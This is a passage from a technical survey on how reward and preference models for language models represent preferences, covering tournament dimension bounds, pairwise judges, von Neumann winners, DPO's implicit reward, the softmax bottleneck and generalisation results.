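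Even so, a similar conclusion follows from Rajkumar and colleagues' method of reversing results. For every $k$, there is a tournament that $k$ blocks can represent, but not after we add a response that beats all the others. To see why, take a smallest tournament that $k$ blocks cannot represent, and choose any response in it. Reverse all results between the responses that beat it and the rest, so that it now beats every other response. Negating the vectors of the responses that originally beat it has the same effect, so $k$ blocks can't represent the new tournament either. But if we remove the chosen response from the original tournament, $k$ blocks can represent what is left, because it is smaller. Negating the same vectors then gives a representation of the new tournament without the chosen response.

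#### Real tournaments

Rajkumar and colleagues examined 114 real tournaments with 5 to 23 items, drawn from elections and from preferences about sushi, cars and other things. One block was enough to represent 76 of them. These include any tournaments without cycles, which a single reward could also represent. For the remaining tournaments with up to nine items, their method gave upper bounds of four or six dimensions (two or three blocks).

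Their upper bound relies on one extra block being able to change all of a single response's results. In the new block, we give that response the vector (1, 0) and every other response $j$ a vector $(0, u_j)$. The others then score zero against each other, while the chosen response scores $u_j$ against $j$. So we can start with a ranking in one block and add a block for each response that beats something ranked above it. In the four-response example, with the ranking D, A, B, C, only C beats something ranked above it, so the total is two blocks. Reversing results by negating vectors can reduce the number of blocks further.

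### How many dimensions the worst cases need

Rajkumar and colleagues prove that some tournaments on $n$ items need at least $\sqrt{n}$ dimensions, using an argument related to Forster's bound on sign rank. With 10,000 responses, some tournaments therefore need at least 100 dimensions, and 10,000 are always enough. They observe that the number of dimensions needed would grow in proportion to $n$ if their conjecture about certain highly regular tournaments were true.

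A counting argument proves linear growth without relying on that conjecture. With $n$ responses in $d$ dimensions, the vectors have $nd$ coordinates, and each pair's score is a polynomial of degree 2 in these coordinates. Warren's theorem bounds the number of sign patterns, or combinations of signs, that a set of polynomials can have. In the form given by *Improved Generalization Bound and Learning of Sparsity Patterns for Data-Driven Low-Rank Approximation* (2022), $N$ polynomials of degree at most $\Delta$ in $\nu$ variables have at most $(8eN\Delta/\nu)^{\nu}$ sign patterns when $N \ge \nu$. *Sign rank versus VC dimension* (Alon, Moran and Yehudayoff, 2015) uses Warren's theorem in the same way to prove lower bounds on sign rank.

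Here $N = n(n-1)/2$, $\Delta = 2$ and $\nu = nd$. There are $2^{n(n-1)/2}$ tournaments, so representing all of them requires

$$\left(\frac{8e(n-1)}{d}\right)^{nd} \ge 2^{\,n(n-1)/2}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad d\,\log_2\frac{8e(n-1)}{d} \ge \frac{n-1}{2}.$$

This fails unless $d$ is at least about $n/17$, or 586 dimensions for 10,000 responses. Most random tournaments are also hard cases. With $n/20$ dimensions, the model can represent at most about $2^{0.88N}$ of the $2^N$ possible patterns, a share that quickly approaches zero as $n$ grows.

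This limit applies to each prompt separately, because the response vectors also depend on the prompt. Human preferences are much more regular than random tournaments, and training often compares only a few responses at a time. Four blocks can represent any antisymmetric table for a group of eight responses. But the encoder has to compute each response's vector without access to the other seven, so the same vector has to give the right preference against any response it might be compared with.

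### Reading both responses together

A joint pair model avoids this difficulty by processing the prompt and both responses in one pass. PairRM, for example, concatenates the three texts and predicts which response is better. Its scores don't have to be products of separate vectors, so it can represent dominant responses, cycles and any combination of them, within the limits of what one pass can compute. It can also compare the responses directly, for example to find the line where two solutions diverge.

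The disadvantage is that this takes more compute. Comparing every pair among 100 responses takes 4,950 passes, one per pair, while the General Preference Model takes only 100.

A joint model's score also may not change sign when the two responses are swapped. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* points out that causal attention and position encodings treat the two responses differently, and that shuffling them during training reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that RRM-7B, a pairwise reward model, scored 75.8 on an instruction-following benchmark with the responses in one order and 29.6 with them in the other. *AesRM* (2026), a paper on judging videos, found that swapping the videos changed which one another model, UniRM, preferred in 29.9% of pairs on one benchmark and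 10.4% on a second.

Running the model in both orders and taking half the difference makes the score exactly antisymmetric:

$$s(y,y') = \tfrac12\big(g(y,y') - g(y',y)\big).$$

This sacrifices no expressiveness, since a joint model $g$ that is already antisymmetric stays the same, but it doubles the number of passes.

*Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) compared scoring several responses in a shared context with scoring each one alone. The shared context improved the choice of the top response on two collections of responses, made little difference on a third, and made the choice worse on RM-Bench.

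### Training when no single reward exists

If preferences contain a cycle, "the response with the highest reward" may not exist. A common alternative is the von Neumann winner, a probability distribution over responses that does at least as well as any other distribution when the two compete. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* notes that one always exists, because the two competitors in this game have the same options and opposite interests. Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model $\pi$ towards such a distribution by solving

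$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\pi'}\ P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

where the probability is an average over responses drawn from the two models.

If one response beats all the others, the von Neumann winner assigns it probability 1. In Xing's example, A beats both alternatives, so the von Neumann winner is A, although Bradley-Terry ranks B first. For a cycle of three responses in which each beats the next with the same probability, the von Neumann winner assigns each response probability 1/3.

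With unequal preferences, the result depends on whether training uses probabilities or log-odds. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.9, while B beats C and C beats A with probability 0.6. The solution based on probabilities chooses C 67% of the time, and the one based on log-odds, which GPO uses, 73%. In both cases C is the most frequent choice because it beats A, which has the strongest win.

Cycles become more likely as the number of possible responses grows. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if raters rank $n$ responses uniformly at random, the probability of a majority cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast in $n$. Real raters agree much more than random rankings do. A cycle among poor responses also doesn't affect the von Neumann winner if some other response beats them all.

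Methods such as SPPO approach the solution by repeatedly multiplying each response's probability by a factor that grows with its average win rate against the current model. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves that, under its assumptions, the advantage any competitor could have shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds. This guarantee applies to the average of the models from all rounds, but the experiments evaluate models from individual rounds.

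In some newer methods, two competing language models take turns, so that one sees the other's response before writing its own. Formenti and colleagues use such a game to find errors in preference models. The first language model tries to write a response on which several preference models will agree, whatever the alternative, and the second tries to write an alternative on which they disagree. In small experiments with a synthetic judge, this training produced more comparisons in which the preference models' average prediction reversed a clear preference. Developers could send such comparisons to human annotators, whose answers would help correct the preference model before a language model learns to exploit its errors.

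## The reward implied by a fine-tuned policy

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human preferences without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the model's own probabilities then define a reward. The policy is the language model being trained, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training.

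### Deriving the implicit reward

RLHF looks for a policy with high reward that stays close to the reference:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, and the positive number $\beta$ sets how heavily it counts. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward:

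$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one response's reward from another's. The remaining term is the implicit reward, $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. DPO puts $\hat r$ into the usual Bradley-Terry loss and adjusts the policy directly.

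Suppose the reference policy answers "Paris" half the time and "I don't know" the other half, the rewards are 2 and 0, and $\beta = 1$. The best policy answers "Paris" 88.1% of the time. Its implicit rewards are $\log(0.881/0.5) = 0.57$ and $\log(0.119/0.5) = -1.43$, which are the original rewards minus 1.43.

Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a constant for each prompt. They prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward is equivalent to an implicit reward. For any reward $r$, the formula for $\pi_r$ defines a policy whose implicit reward is $r(x,y) - \beta\log Z(x)$, which is equivalent to $r$ because $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. The argument works only if the reference gives every response a positive probability and the policy can take whatever probabilities the formula requires. A real language model may not meet the second condition.

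Since the policy's probabilities add up to one, the average of $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ over responses sampled from the reference policy is one. If some responses have positive implicit rewards, others must have negative ones, even if all the responses are good. The implicit reward is a single number per response, so it cannot represent a preference cycle. Dong and colleagues' split of the loss also applies to DPO.

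Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods are equivalent only if the reference is good enough. Suppose the reference answers "Paris" 1% of the time and "I don't know" 99% of the time. With the same rewards and $\beta$, the best policy answers "Paris" 6.9% of the time, even though its implicit reward is higher for "Paris" by 2. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF have different objectives in such cases. But the derivation doesn't require the best policy to prefer the better response. If the policy is unrestricted and preferences follow Bradley-Terry exactly, both methods still have the same optimum. The implicit reward measures how far training has moved a response's probability, so it can rank responses differently from the probability itself.

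### The softmax bottleneck

A language model computes each next-token score, called a logit, as the inner product of a hidden vector and a token vector. If these vectors have length $D$, the table of logits for all contexts and tokens has rank at most $D$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) describes the resulting limit, known as the softmax bottleneck. The model cannot match all the true next-token probabilities if the table of their logarithms has rank above $D$ no matter what constant is added to each context's row.

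Godey and Artzi prove that, despite this limit, two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability in every context, for any vocabulary size. We can place the tokens around a circle, as in the earlier ranking example, and point the hidden vector at the token we want. As the vector's length grows from zero, that token's probability rises continuously from an equal share towards 1, so some length gives the right value. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, study the same question for the several most likely tokens.

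A model needs more dimensions to represent contexts with many plausible continuations. After "the cat sat on the", for example, the next word could be "mat", "floor" or "couch". *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, August 2026) considers contexts in which $k$ tokens are equally likely and all others are impossible. The minimum number of dimensions a model needs to represent every such distribution is $2k$.

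The polynomials that ranked $k$ relevant items first also work here. Give the token at position $t$ the vector $(t, t^2, \dots, t^{2k})$. A suitable hidden vector then produces the logits

$$-c\,(t-a_1)^2(t-a_2)^2\cdots(t-a_k)^2,$$

up to a constant that the softmax ignores, where $a_1, \dots, a_k$ are the positions of the $k$ plausible tokens. These tokens have logit 0 and all the others have negative logits. As $c$ grows, the probabilities come as close as we like to $1/k$ for each plausible token and 0 for the rest.

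By this count, a width of 4,096 is enough for 2,048 equally likely tokens. A real model computes its hidden vectors imperfectly, and allowing for small errors multiplies the required width by about $\log(V/k)$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size. Ambiguous contexts also take more parameters to store. Zucchet and colleagues show that, for random hidden vectors, the number of contexts whose distributions the output layer can store is proportional to $1/k$, up to logarithmic factors.

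### From one token to a whole response

For single-token responses, the bottleneck limits the implicit reward directly. The reward table is $\beta$ times the difference between the policy's and the reference's log-probability tables. Up to a constant for each prompt, each of these tables has rank at most $D$, so the reward table has rank at most $2D$. For a width of $D = 4{,}096$, this limit is 8,192, a quarter of the size of a 32,768-token vocabulary.

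The implicit reward of a longer response is a sum over its tokens:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. From the second token onwards, the hidden vector depends on the prompt and part of the response together. The sum is therefore not an inner product of one vector for the prompt and one for the response. Each possible beginning of a response has its own table of prompts and next tokens, and only these separate tables have limited rank. For two-token responses there are 32,769 beginnings, including the empty one, so the bound on the whole table's rank rises to about 268 million. That is a quarter of the number of two-token responses.

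If only a finite set of prompts and responses matters, hidden vectors of length one are enough. Every response ends with a special token that marks the end of the text. Give this token the vector 1 and all other tokens the vector 0. A hidden value of $h$ then gives the end token the probability

$$\frac{e^h}{e^h + V - 1},$$

which can be any number between 0 and 1. The hidden value at that point depends on the prompt and the complete response, so a policy with powerful enough lower layers can choose this probability separately for every pair. Lowering it reduces the total probability of that response by any factor we like. We can therefore produce any differences in reward between the listed responses. If one response is the beginning of another, we set the shorter one first and correct for its effect on the longer one.

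This policy would write gibberish, because it can make all other tokens equally likely. But it would rank the listed responses as required, and the DPO loss depends only on the differences between their rewards. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which DPO often produced policies that gave even preferred responses a probability near zero.

The bottleneck matters again if the rewards must be right for all possible responses. The reward and the reference policy then determine every next-token probability, and the table of those probabilities' logarithms may have too high a rank for the model to represent. A scalar head doesn't have this constraint because it doesn't have to produce probabilities that add up to one.

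#### Low rank that comes from training

The probabilities of trained language models may have more structure than the architecture requires. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) computed next-token logits for every combination of about 10,000 text openings and 10,000 continuations, and found that low-rank matrices approximate these logits well. If the approximation holds, the log-probability of a whole response is close to an inner product of a prompt vector and a response vector, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The language model then behaves roughly like a two-tower scorer.

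The softmax bottleneck doesn't explain this pattern, which appears early in training. In one 7-billion-parameter model, the $i$-th singular value shrank roughly as $i^{-0.536}$. In an untrained model with about 1 billion parameters, the exponent was only 0.374. When the exponent is above 0.5, a fixed rank achieves any given relative error however large the table is, while below 0.5 the rank needed for a small error grows with the table. But 0.536 is only just above 0.5, so if the same power law held for ever larger tables, halving the relative error would take more than 200 million times the rank.

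Golowich and colleagues also found that the approximation preserves next-token probabilities well at a moderate rank. They could continue a text by combining the model's outputs on unrelated, nonsensical prompts. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) builds a theory of learning on this low-rank structure. However, these measurements are of individual language models' probabilities. An implicit reward compares two models, and the difference between them could have a very different pattern from either.

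### When a separate reward model helps

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ask whether it is better to train a reward model first or use DPO when one of the function classes is too small. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so any difference comes from what the models can represent. They judge the final policy by its true expected reward minus the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

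One of their constructions has three responses. Suppose a formal reply and a casual reply are both good, with reward 1, and a reply that mixes the two styles is bad, with reward 0. Formality is 1 for the formal reply, −1 for the casual one and 0 for the mixed one. The reference policy chooses each reply a third of the time, and $\beta = 0.1$.

If the policy is restricted so that the logarithm of a reply's probability is a constant plus $u$ times its formality, the probabilities of the two good replies and the mixture are proportional to $e^u$, $e^{-u}$ and 1. The policy cannot make both good replies more likely than the mixture, because the mixture's log-probability is always halfway between theirs.

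An unrestricted reward model learns the true rewards. Reinforcement learning then makes $u$ either large and positive or large and negative, so one good reply gets over 99.99% of the probability. The policy loses variety but avoids the bad reply.

DPO instead fits $u$ to the comparisons. People choose the formal reply over the mixture as often as they choose the casual reply over it, and when the formal and casual replies are compared, they choose each equally often. A positive $u$ fits the preference for the formal reply over the mixture better and the preference for the casual reply over the mixture worse, and a negative $u$ does the reverse. The loss is therefore lowest at $u = 0$, and the policy keeps writing the bad reply a third of the time.

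The result reverses if the reward must be linear in formality and the policy is unrestricted. The best linear reward gives all three replies the same score, so reinforcement learning leaves the reference policy unchanged. DPO can now fit the preferences exactly, and it divides nearly all the probability between the two good replies. With the numbers above, the final policies are as follows.

| What is restricted | Reward model, then reinforcement learning | DPO |
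|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.959 | 0.959 |
| Policy only | 0.890 | 0.667 |
| Reward only | 0.667 | 0.959 |
| Both, in the same way | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Shi and colleagues prove that if only the policy class is too small, DPO never does better than a separate reward model, and if only the reward class is too small, DPO never does worse. If both are too small but can represent equivalent rewards, the two methods perform equally well. If both are too small and one is larger, either method can do better. Online DPO, which collects new comparisons between the current policy's responses, can beat both methods when the two classes are equally limited, but it can't always make up for a policy class that is too small.

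It isn't obvious whether the reward model or the policy is usually the weaker class. Reward models have sometimes been much smaller than the policies they train, with 6 billion parameters against 175 billion in one well-known system, which favours DPO. Shi and colleagues nevertheless expect the policy to be the weaker class more often. A reward model scores a finished response, but the best policy's probabilities for the first token depend on how good all the possible continuations would be, so even a simple reward can require complicated token probabilities.

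### How implicit rewards generalise

In practice, reward models also differ in how well they judge responses unlike those in their training data. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained explicit reward models (the standard kind with a scalar head) and DPO policies on the same preferences, starting from three language models with 2 or 7 billion parameters. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of experiments on new examples from the training dataset, and in more than 90% on other datasets. The DPO policies' implicit rewards were 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at worst.

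The difference also affected further training. Lin and colleagues used each kind of reward to label a DPO policy's new responses, then trained the policy on those labels. After two rounds, the policy's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 was 13.86% with the explicit reward and 11.13% with the implicit one.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Both kinds of reward model were trained from the same starting model, on the same data and with the same loss. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. UltraFeedback contains general chat, and RewardMATH contains solutions to mathematical problems.

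| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Same responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit reward did much worse when the wording changed but the meaning or subject stayed similar. It did better when a model trained on chat had to judge mathematics and code, so the disadvantage Lin and colleagues found does not hold for every change of data.

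#### Why wording matters so much

In a smaller experiment, Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over those that disagreed. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward was still perfect, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

The probabilities of all tokens in a given context sum to one, so training that raises the probability of "Yes" can lower that of "Sure", even though the two words mean the same. The implicit reward of a paraphrase can therefore fall when the original's rises. An explicit reward depends instead on the hidden vector of the whole response, which is often similar for responses with similar meanings.

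Razin and colleagues prove a version of this for one-token responses when the hidden vectors stay fixed. The difference in implicit reward between two responses to the same prompt then depends only on the vectors of those two tokens. Each training step changes only the vectors of the tokens being compared. Two tokens that never appear in training keep their original vectors, so their implicit rewards stay equal and the model ranks them no better than chance. An explicit reward can still rank them correctly if their hidden vectors are suitably arranged.

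This failure comes from learning, not from a lack of expressiveness. For any single prompt with a nonzero hidden vector, some choice of token vectors would rank the unseen tokens correctly, but gradient descent never changes the unseen tokens' vectors. The implicit version also has one trainable vector for every token in the vocabulary, while the explicit version has only one in total. In the larger experiments, where the hidden vectors could change too, the implicit reward did better on mathematics and code, which is further evidence against a general lack of expressiveness.

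#### Other explanations

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them. This counts against another explanation, that the model has to learn to write good responses as well, which may be harder. To score every correct response at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one, the policy need not raise the total probability of correct responses by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$, which is about 148 when $\delta = 5\beta$. If the reference writes a correct response once in a trillion attempts, the policy can meet this condition and still almost always write an incorrect one.

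One experiment compared implicit and explicit rewards on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. On new networks, the implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward. The policy used to compute the implicit reward generated no correct routes.

Learning an implicit reward may also take more data. Shi and colleagues study two-token responses in which the first token's reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. In the best policy, the first token's probability also depends on the likely second token, so it can involve all $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, an efficient method learns the explicit reward with an error of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, apart from logarithmic factors, while DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$. With $d = 10{,}000$,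 $k = 10$ and $n = 100{,}000$, these expressions are 0.03 and 0.1. Above about a million comparisons, for the same $d$ and $k$, DPO's lower bound is the smaller of the two and no longer shows that DPO is worse. A slower method learns the explicit reward with an error of order $k\log d/n$, which keeps the advantage over DPO at every $n$.

The output layer can make learning harder even when it doesn't limit what the model can represent. Godey and Artzi trained a model with hidden vectors of length 576 on texts that repeat a single token. Two dimensions are enough for this task, but with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, the model didn't learn it at any learning rate they tried. They trace the problem to the training signal. In several families of language models, 95–99% of the size of the desired change in the logits lay in directions that no change to the hidden vector could produce. They studied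 ordinary next-token training, so their results don't show how much of DPO's weakness has the same cause.
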